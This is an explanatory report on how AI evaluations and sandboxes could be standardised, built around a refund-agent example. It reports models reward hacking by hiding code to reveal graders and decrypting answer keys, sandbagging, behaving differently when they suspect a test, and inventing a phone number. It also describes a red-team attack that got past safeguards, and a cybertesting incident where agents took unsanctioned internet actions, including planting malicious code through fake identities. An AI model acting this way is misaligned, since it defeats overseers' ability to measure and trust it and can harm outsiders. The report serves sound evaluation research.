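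The chatbot's developer might object that some safeguards were inactive on that interface, so the success rate in the test (q) differs from the success rate in the field (p). The nonprofit might reply that it got comparable results on the website.

If the results are close, the reply largely answers the objection. But "comparable" could mean a difference of one point or eight. A standard could settle such disputes in advance by requiring the evaluator to run the same questions through both interfaces and publish both error rates. It should also require the evaluator to report where the questions came from, because a 10% error rate on the nonprofit's questions may not match the rate on the questions voters ask. Neither side's argument about interfaces addresses the mix of questions.

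The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory. A developer interface, one of the guidance's examples, would suit a test for a company that builds its own product on that interface, but not a test of what voters see on a website. The evaluator therefore has to write down the use before choosing the interface.

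### What a standard would require

The table gives six requirements and shows how each might be worded for the refund agent. The numbers are examples, and a committee would have to debate them.

| Requirement | Possible wording for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Description of the intended use | List the customers, languages, kinds of request, tools and spending limit, with each kind's share of last quarter's requests |
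| Task sampling | Draw at least 200 requests at random from those records, within each kind, and list any exclusions |
| Matched users and tools | Use the interface, filters and tools that customers will get; compare simulated customers with real people on the same tasks |
| Human baseline | Have the shop's staff handle a random subset under the same rules and with the same information |
| Check against field outcomes | Within 90 days of launch, score 100 random closed cases by the test's own rule and publish both results |
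| Limit on the claim | State the version, uses and period to which the result applies |

The description has to cover people as well as tasks, because questions that suit an expert can misrepresent what a novice will get from the same model, as Hong and colleagues' trial shows. A new shop without records could use a similar shop's records or its own staff's old email. But customers may write differently to a machine than to staff, and cheats will adapt once they find a weakness, so the shares need updating after launch.

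The requirement that simulated customers resemble real ones is the hardest to write, because the evaluator has to show that the resemblance is close enough. One solution is to have a small group of people play the customer on a sample of the same tasks. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with simulated customers and 65% with people, the simulation is too easy. A committee could set a tolerance of, say, five percentage points, though the comparison would need enough conversations to measure a difference that small. Isolating the agent in a sandbox may also make the conditions less realistic, but that is a separate problem of sandbox design.

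Without a human baseline, people may credit the AI with results they could have achieved without it. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of novices with AI grew the cells, but so did 55.3% of those with only the internet. The researchers had not expected the task to be so easy. Similarly, how promising an agent looks when it gets 52% of the refund shop's cases right depends on whether the staff get 45% or 95% right.

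The later check is the only requirement that measures the field success rate directly. It must draw from all closed cases, including those in which the customer gave up, because a sample of complaints would miss the cases where an agent cheated and nobody noticed. Few buyers will do this unprompted. In March 2026, NIST published a separate report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. Over time, the checks would also show whether agents with higher test scores regularly do better in the field. If they do, the score has ecological validity in Brunswik's original sense.

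Evaluators could easily prevent many misunderstandings by stating the limits of their claims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state for which people, tasks and settings their findings should hold. Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, made the same point about psychology in an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022), where he wrote that naming the variables in the environment "makes explicit the permissible generalization". The refund evaluator might write that her result covers refunds of up to $100 in English, for one version of the agent, until the shop changes its policy or tools. A buyer could then see that the result does not cover insurance claims.

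### How existing proposals compare

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) has the widest scope. It collects practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which the EU's Code of Practice also requires. The practices cover benchmarks and studies of how much AI helps people, from design to documentation. A standards committee could draw on them, but they set no requirements for evaluators to meet.

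Kelly and colleagues come closer to the form of a standard. They write 33 guidelines as requirements, each with a rationale and instructions, and intend them partly as a blueprint for standards. They also set a demanding threshold for new causal claims. If the AI had no effect, a result at least as strong as the one observed should occur by chance in no more than 1 in 200 trials. The guidelines apply only to randomised trials with human participants, so the shop could use them to test whether AI helps its staff, but not to test an agent that issues refunds by itself.

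In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give up large samples to make tests more realistic. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent, and researchers then read the logs closely. In the first example, an agent had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find login details it already had.

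The logs also showed two problems that an evaluator would have missed by recording only whether the app was published. When Apple's form required a telephone number, the agent invented one, and the published app had a sound switch that did nothing.

This method is good at showing that something is possible and can give governments and companies early warning. It cannot show how often the agent would succeed, because one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. They recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, record interventions, release logs, monitor the agent live, do trial runs and report costs. A standard could include all of this, but the shop would still need a sample of its own requests.

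The FRAME project tries to combine realism with scale. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, plan to have thousands of remote participants use AI systems in set scenarios and report what they did, including when they ignored the system or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same scenarios. Because task mix could not explain a difference between the two sets of results, the difference would measure the part of the conditions gap that comes from replacing scripts with people. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into figures that organisations can compare.

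FRAME is still a plan. Its participants would act out scenarios, and someone pretending to have lost $90 may be more patient than someone who really has. The scenarios will match a shop's mix of requests only if the sponsor supplies that mix.

FRAME grew out of a broader criticism of benchmarks. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that they measure a system's immediate output, while the public and policymakers also want to know its longer-term effects on work and society. For example, a shop's agent might pay every refund correctly while the staff forget how to handle the difficult ones. An evaluation standard for refund agents need not cover that loss of skill, but it should make clear that its claim excludes it.

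### Cost and repetition

The evidence partly supports the objection that realistic tests take too much time and money and cannot be repeated exactly. Participants in the laboratory trial spent a total of roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the trial was still too small. The App Store evaluation cost about $1,000 for a single run. A hundred runs would cost $100,000 and require Apple to review a hundred breathing apps. Even the psychologists who championed Brunswik's method often failed to follow it. Dhami and colleagues found that, among these psychologists' studies that used invented cases instead of real ones, 79% combined the features mechanically, which can produce cases that never occur in life.

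For the refund agent, though, getting much of the benefit takes little work. Reweighting the test score requires only the shop's records and a few minutes of arithmetic. Checking 100 closed cases at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours and gives a margin of error of about 10 points, which is crude but more than enough to reveal a 30-point gap. A standard could require a larger sample when an error would cost more, such as when an agent approves insurance claims.

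Repeatability is a more serious difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues point out that standardisation is partly why benchmarks are less valid, so a standard cannot have both perfect realism and identical conditions. But evaluators can repeat a procedure without reusing the same items. If two evaluators each draw 200 requests from the same records by the same rule, they will test the agent on different customers, and their scores should usually fall within about 10 points of each other. A larger difference would suggest that one evaluator had departed from the rule or that the agent had changed. The shop could also keep a fixed set of tasks for comparing one version of the agent with the next. Brunswik himself accepted that such hybrids are often desirable in practice.

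The objection is strongest for rare and severe harms. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon cannot wait for field outcomes, and nobody should stage a full rehearsal. She has to use safer substitutes, and her report should list what they leave out. Hong and colleagues reported that participants in their trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one process. Those omissions made the work easier than it would be in practice, but the participants' inexperience with AI may have made the models look less useful than they could be. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

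## What distorts an evaluation score

An evaluation score can be misleading even if the evaluator draws her tasks from the shop's own records and uses the same interface as its customers. The agent may run out of budget, copy the answers or behave better because it recognises the test. Some of these errors raise the score and others lower it, so she cannot allow for them all with one safety margin.

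### The claim decides what counts as an error

If a model refuses to write a computer virus, the refusal interferes with a test of its hacking skill but is the result measured in a test of its safeguards. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 therefore matches each kind of claim to a harness and to the evidence an evaluator should report.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling: the best a system can plausibly do | The strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, budget, cost and elicitation advice, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in |
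| Controlled comparison: one system does better than another under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared set-up, its cost and its known limits |
| Safeguard strength: the safeguards withstand a given attacker | The strongest credible attack by that attacker, including custom software | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness and the budget |

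The result of a safeguard test depends on how hard the testers try to get past the safeguards. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing an attack that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They also built a custom harness that repeated the attack across many steps. A test with simpler prompts would have shown only how the safeguards hold up against less determined attackers. OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

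OpenAI wrote this advice as a developer, but not all of it serves a developer's interests. Strong elicitation can produce a high score, which may show that the company's model is dangerous. The playbook is incomplete, since a footnote leaves open how to test propensity and the table has no row for the shop's question of how a finished product performs in ordinary use.

### Too little elicitation

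An evaluator who gives an agent a small budget or a poor harness will understate what it can do. One example is the gain of up to 59% in UK AISI's cyber-attack exercises, reported in OpenAI's playbook. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from UK AISI's own researchers on seven benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose by an average of about 12 percentage points when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, though the test used only 12 of the problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget about 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

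Plotting the score against the budget shows whether the agent needed a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving faster than that at 100 million tokens. The oldest and newest models had levelled off, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest was already completing a high share of the steps. If the curve is still rising, the report should present the score as a lower bound.

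The refund evaluator cannot use a threshold of 0.3 points, because one extra success in 120 trials raises the score by 0.8 points. She can instead count the trials that ended because the agent ran out of turns or tokens, and rerun those with higher limits.

Evaluators can also inflate a score by giving the model too much help. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any of them was right. In half of the runs on their five main benchmarks, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Allowing resubmissions is a reasonable way to look for the upper limit of a model's ability, but an agent working for a shop may pay a customer based on its first answer.

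### Reward hacking

Reward hacking usually raises the score. METR reports many of its results as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking.

For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating affected the score more than anything else. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the evaluator discards those runs, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The 95% range for the 71-hour figure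 was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can understate capability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Discarding the runs in which a model cheated can also distort the result if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

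METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR looks for cheating across six runs of each task. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review these runs and decide whether to change the scores. Subtle cheating that these checks miss will still count as a success.

A report should state which rule it uses to count trials in which the agent copied a leaked answer, and give the score under the alternatives. Suppose the refund evaluator accidentally left a note in the order database with the correct answer to one task, and the agent copied it in all three trials. The agent's score is 85% if those trials count as successes, 82.5% if they count as failures and 84.6% if she discards them.

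### Contamination

A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find them online during the test. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both in *TheoPhysEval* by collecting 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. They ran five agents with and without web search. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 problems with search and 46 without. One of the weaker agents solved 21 with search and 26 without. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

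The comparison is good evidence that the agents did not simply look up the answers. It cannot detect answers learned in training, because a model would have them in both runs. Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that answers had leaked into the training data, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The agents had evidently memorised much of the physics literature, since they could use formulas from papers they could not look up. That is not contamination if the claim is about solving physics problems, because a physicist would look up the formulas.

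The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes keeping a large part of any test set private as a control. If an agent gets 90% of the published items right but only 70% of equally hard private ones, contamination is a likely explanation. An evaluation report should state when the evaluator wrote the items, which are public, and whether the agent could search the web.

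Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a second-hand summary, describes a more elaborate case. On a benchmark of 1,266 problems, the model found the answers to nine in public sources. For two more, it identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. The behaviour is alarming, but the 11 problems together could have raised the score by less than one point.

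### Refusals

A refusal lowers a capability score without showing that the model lacks the skill. For tests of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI one version close to the released model and another that refused less often. CAISI's experts used the second version when the first refused. Evaluators should report how many samples involved refusals and check by hand some of those that an automatic grader labels as refusals.

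The shop needs a different rule. If a filter blocks a conversation because the customer is returning a kitchen knife, the trial should count as a failure, since real customers will face the same filter. The filter can also raise the score on tasks where the agent should not pay, because a blocked agent makes no payment and so appears to have judged correctly.

### Faulty tasks and answer keys

Errors in an answer key can raise or lower a score. Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra failed one problem, but they had at first marked it wrong on several others. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case. On a test of 50 problems, each such correction changes the score by two percentage points.

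An evaluator who re-examines only the answers marked wrong will tend to raise the score, because she will find correct answers that were failed under a wrong key but miss incorrect answers that were passed under one. This bias was probably small in *TheoPhysEval*, where a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. It is greater for refunds, because an agent choosing only between paying and not paying will often match a wrong key. A standard could require the evaluator to check the keys for all the failures and a random sample of the passes, and to report the score before and after any corrections.

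Errors in an answer key distort measures of an agent's confidence even more, as Princeton University's comment to NIST explains. An agent that is confident and correct will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, almost all agents appeared better at predicting their own success.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This matters most when a low score would lead a developer or government to treat a dangerous model as safe. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has found sandbagging in at least two models. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities, and its *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records similar evidence for a version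 of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator can check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by running the same test with and without giving the model a reason to fail. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, the reason was that a high score might lead the developer to remove capabilities or block the model's release. OpenAI's system card reports that the model still scored 99.6% on a test where it had an incentive to stay below 50%. But 52% of those samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none when it had no reason to fail. In some, it called the exercise a sandbagging test.

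GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have held back from sandbagging because it recognised what Apollo was looking for. The score fits both explanations, so a report needs to state alongside it how often the model recognised that it was being tested. A shop has little reason to pay for this check on a refund agent, so a standard could require it only for tests of dangerous capabilities.

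### Evaluation awareness

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. They showed each model transcripts of both kinds and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they consider whether they are being tested unprompted or act on it.

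The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as concealing important information from a user, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. But Knecht and colleagues' *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports at most small effects from similar edits to open-weight models. Both results may be right, since the experiments used different models.

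In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the model might suspect a test mainly when the hazard is obvious, and obvious hazards are easier to avoid. Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, but guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

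### When disclosure is not enough

If awareness is rare and visible, disclosing it is usually enough. Suppose that awareness did cause the whole difference in unsafe rates in *SayDo*. A model that suspected a test in 6% of episodes would have a measured unsafe rate of 38.1%, close to its 39% rate when unaware. If it suspected a test in 52% of episodes, the measured rate would be 31.2%, but a reader who had separate rates for aware and unaware episodes could still see the 39%. If it suspected a test in nearly all episodes, the evaluator would have too few unaware episodes to estimate that rate.

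This correction depends on awareness showing up in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, methods that examine the model's internal activity found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while awareness appeared in its written reasoning in 0.8%. Forkast quotes Apollo as saying of GPT-5.6 Sol that a drop in stated awareness could mean either that the model is less aware or that its awareness is harder to see.

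A model's awareness that it is being tested does little harm to most capability tests, because the model will normally still try to do well. But it can invalidate a test of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes what is apparently the same case, in which the evaluator considered its tests unreliable because the model mentioned being tested so often. Three months later, Apollo published findings on Meta's Muse Spark, although that model had the highest rate of awareness Apollo had seen. So Apollo does not seem to apply a fixed cut-off, and a standards committee would have to decide whether to set one.

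Evaluators can make some of these tests useful again if they have deeper access to the model. They need to see its raw reasoning and, ideally, to suppress its internal signs of awareness and check whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed these signs in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argues that without such access, evaluators must assume that awareness materially affects every result. That claim goes further than the evidence, given what Knecht and colleagues found, and Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for. But Apollo is right that an evaluator who sees only the answers often cannot tell whether awareness affected the result.

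A standard should therefore let evaluators report that a test supports no conclusion, as METR and Apollo have in effect done. Otherwise, a client may treat an uninformative test as a pass. For common problems such as wrong refunds, the shop can also use the later check of real cases, where there is no test for the AI to recognise.

### Reliability behind the average

Even an accurate average doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

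One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the refund agent's 40 tasks, 27 had the same result in all three trials and count as 1. The other 13 were mixed and count as 1/9 each, so its consistency is (27 + 13/9) / 40 = 0.71. An agent that always passed 34 tasks and always failed the other six would have the same 85% average but a consistency of 1.

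The number of trials affects this measure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but chance alone would raise its average score to 0.33 with three trials and 0.20 with five. A standard should therefore fix the number of trials. The Princeton University researchers used five, and they asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, not an option.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. They alter the wording of requests, the format of data and the reliability of tools. They measure predictability by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results, so a wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers the score far more than one given with 55%. The safety score is 1 minus how often the agent breaks a rule multiplied by how serious the violations are.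 They leave safety out of the overall score because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that did something catastrophic in one task out of 50 would still score 0.98 on safety.

These measures suit the refund shop well. The Princeton researchers report in their comment that agents often handled failing tools but had trouble when a request was reworded. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Two benchmarks are too few to show how agents behave everywhere. The equal weights in the overall score are a choice, so a report should give each measure separately.

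### A specimen reporting form

The form below turns these points into clauses. Its entries are invented and continue the example of 40 tasks with three trials each. Here the evaluator counts the three copied answers as failures.

| The report must give | Specimen entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the agent, as customers will use it, correctly settles requests of up to $100 in English; not a capability ceiling |
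| System | Agent version 2.3 with the shop's own harness, tools and filters; versions of the models behind the agent and the simulated customer |
| Main score | 99 of 120 trials, 82.5%; margin of about 8 points for similar tasks |
| Budget | 30 turns; two trials reached the limit and failed again with 60 |
| Reward hacking | Reviewers read all 102 apparent successes and found three copied answers; 85% if these count as successes, 84.6% without them |
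| Contamination | All tasks come from unpublished records; the agent has no web access |
| Refusals | A filter blocked two trials; both count as failures |
| Answer key | Two members of staff checked all 40 tasks; one is ambiguous about purchase and delivery dates; 82.9% without it |
| Deliberate underperformance | Not tested; the claim does not concern a dangerous capability |
| Evaluation awareness | The agent mentioned a test in four trials and succeeded in three; it succeeded in 96 of the other 116; the evaluator had no access to its internals |
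| Consistency | 25 of 40 tasks right in all three trials; outcome consistency 0.71 |
| Robustness | 70% with reworded requests (ratio 0.85); 77.5% when the payment service times out (ratio 0.94) |
| Forbidden attempts | At least one in six of the 25 tasks that the agent always got right; the largest was a blocked refund of $900 |
| Interests | The shop paid for the test; the vendor could remove trade secrets from the report but not change its findings |

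Outcome consistency is still 0.71 after the evaluator re-scores the copied answers, because the agent now fails that task every time. This figure alone doesn't show the correction, so the form also has a field for the main score.

Most of these clauses concern disclosure, so an evaluator could comply with them and still have run a poor test. A committee could add minimum requirements where practice is more settled, such as human review of a sample of successes and a rule, fixed in advance, for how to score cheating. It should also require a reason for every "not tested". The Government of Canada points to an existing report template from CAISI, but warns that templates must stay flexible enough for different kinds of evaluation. It also advises evaluators to withhold private test items and attack methods from the public, and to share them with trusted bodies where necessary. The shop could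 publish this form without publishing its 40 tasks.

The entry on interests should cover who could stop publication as well as who paid. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

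## What a standard for sandbox design would specify

The refund evaluator's reporting form covers the agent, its budget and its score, but not the sandbox it ran in. A mistake in setting up the sandbox can do more damage than a wrong score. If an engineer copies the shop's settings into the sandbox and forgets to replace the payment key, the agent will pay out real money when it issues test refunds.

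A sandbox has to limit harm, keep conditions the same across runs, resemble the setting in which the agent will work, and leave a record that others can check. These aims can conflict, as when testing an agent that makes payments for a shop. The shop's real payment service would be the most realistic test, but it would move real money and behave differently from day to day. A fake service that never fails is safe and repeatable, but evaluators would miss an agent that pays twice when a payment request seems to fail. The right balance depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about the agent.

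### Eight parts of a sandbox

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define a sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, watching it, intervening and keeping evidence. They work at Fujitsu and write mostly about robots, vehicles and industrial plants, but their definition also covers software agents. They write it as a tuple, or ordered list of parts:

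S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

| Part | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | Version 2.3 with the shop's harness, tools and filters |
| E | Environment | Copied order database, fake payment service, simulated customers |
| B | Boundary | Network rules that block everything else |
| C | Inputs the evaluator can vary | Customers' requests, order records, payment time-outs |
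| M | Monitoring | A log of every message, tool call and attempted connection |
| I | Intervention | A switch that halts the agent and cancels its access |
| A | Artifacts, the evidence kept | Logs, task files, settings and versions |
| R | Residual risk | Tricks that no simulated customer tried; customer details that reach the company hosting the model |

A committee could use the tuple as a list of headings, which would make omissions easy to see. An evaluator with nothing to write under I, for example, has no way to stop an agent that goes wrong.

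A complete description still doesn't show that the agent is ready for customers. Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that connect a sandbox result to a claim about real use. They concern how faithful the environment is, which situations the test covered, what the monitors could see, how well the boundary held, whether the result transfers to the real setting, and who reviews the evidence. They then grade the evidence for each thing the claim depends on as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and give the claim the lowest of these grades:

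L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of supports whose failure would by itself invalidate it, and e(d) is the grade of support d. Suppose the shop claims that its agent can safely use the real payment account. The evidence might be strong for logging and repeatability, moderate for the realism of the customers, and absent for any limit on a faulty agent's payments from that account. The claim's grade is then "absent", and better logs would not raise it.

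Singh and colleagues give the same grade to agents that do well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two tests with imitation websites and tools. Success on these tests supports the claim that an agent can complete tasks with the sandbox's tools, but not that it can safely use real accounts. The shop could improve its grade by making the payment service reject any payment above $100 and testing that it does, so that safety would no longer depend on the agent's judgement.

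The rule helps check exaggerated claims, but its result depends on who lists the supports. If the evaluator left out payment limits, the grade would rise from absent to moderate. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a support because its grade is inconvenient, but two honest evaluators could draw up different lists. A standard could reduce this problem by fixing the list for common claims, such as "ready to issue refunds of up to $100".

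### Tools, host and network

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes. *Tooling* isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. *Host* isolation stops the model from escaping into or damaging the computer that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls which outside systems it can contact. The table shows how an evaluator might set the axes for three different tests.

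| Test | Tools | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Four fixed tools, no code | Container | Fake services only |
| Agent that repairs the shop's software | Command line and code | Container with tight limits, or a virtual machine | Local copies of software packages |
| Hacking test with safety filters off | Attack tools and code | Virtual machine on separate hardware | Simulated network |

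A container separates programs that share one operating system, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer and is usually harder to escape. The toolkit supports both. It also keeps the model outside the sandbox, where a program called Inspect receives the model's requests and sends the commands into the sandbox. An agent that damages its sandbox therefore doesn't automatically damage the software running the test, although UK AISI warns that future agents might try to attack that software from inside.

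UK AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt these tools, so several leading evaluators already use some of the same sandbox software. But an evaluator can use the toolkit at any level of isolation. A standard would have to state the level a given test needs on each axis separately, because running an agent in a virtual machine doesn't stop it from emailing a stranger.

### What faulty sandboxes do to scores

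Most sandbox faults harm nobody and simply make the score wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks after studying 17 widely used ones and earlier reports of errors. Ten items cover the set-up of tasks:

- The instructions specify tool versions, outside services stay available, and the test halts if one of them fails.
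- Each task starts without leftovers from the previous one, the agent cannot reach the answers, and the environment stays frozen after release.
- Someone has checked the answers and confirmed that the tasks are solvable, ideally with a program that solves them automatically, and has investigated odd results in trial runs.

The rest of the checklist covers scoring and reporting. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faults in task set-up, seven had faults in scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill.

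| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents could replace the tests that graded them | 100% possible without doing any of the work |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Live websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | Agents could reach a server that should have been closed to them | Success rates fell by 10% after the repair |
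| CVE-Bench | The grader accepted a command's presence in a log as proof that it had run | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The grader tried too few kinds of input | Scores 31 points too high |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counted as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |

These effects are not directly comparable, because the SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are what a cheating or idle agent could score, while the KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the output of actual AI systems. Zhu and colleagues also chose prominent benchmarks rather than a random sample, and developers may have fixed some of the faults since.

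Better isolation would have prevented the SWE-Lancer fault and the open server in CVE-Bench, and frozen copies of the websites would have prevented the OSWorld fault. The other three are grading faults, which would occur even in a perfect sandbox. The refund evaluator could repeat the τ-bench mistake unless she checks both what the agent told the customer and whether money moved.

The checklist has had some use. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published research, reports how it meets each part. A separate agent scores the work on data that the agent under test cannot access. The main gap the paper reports is that it has no baseline from human researchers. This is a self-assessment, but it gives outsiders specific statements to check.

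Keeping answers out of reach will probably get harder. NIST warns that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training, so evaluators need to think more about loopholes in their tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What an agent can learn from inside

Even a well-isolated agent can learn a lot from what the evaluator leaves in the sandbox. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Staff blocked its outside connections except a route to the language models it needed, then asked it to find out all it could about how and why they had deployed it.

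The agent identified UK AISI by name. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in a settings file, and it reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of over a thousand model names. Each time the staff removed clues, it recovered the same information another way.

An agent with access to outside services could pass such details on, and an agent that knows who its evaluator is may guess that it is being tested. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would find these details unprompted, because UK AISI told the agent to look. But a standard could require evaluators to run the same exercise before the main test. The evaluator would ask an agent to discover what it can, then remove any personal names and working keys the agent finds and report what remains.

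The standard could not reasonably require that the agent find no sign of a test. UK AISI points out that an agent may also recognise a test because the environment is too empty. The refund agent might be more likely to suspect a test if it sees 40 tidy orders than if it sees several thousand with abandoned baskets and misspelled addresses.

### UK AISI's open internet connection

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models in a total of 122 runs on two simulated networks, where they had to find a protected piece of data. To measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, UK AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents open internet access to download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the runs.

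In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that several cases had come close to causing harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a tenth of its runs would have a 39% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

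Earlier runs also influenced later ones. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators can wipe their own machines between runs, but they cannot reset GitHub. Open internet access therefore made the test less reliable as well as more dangerous.

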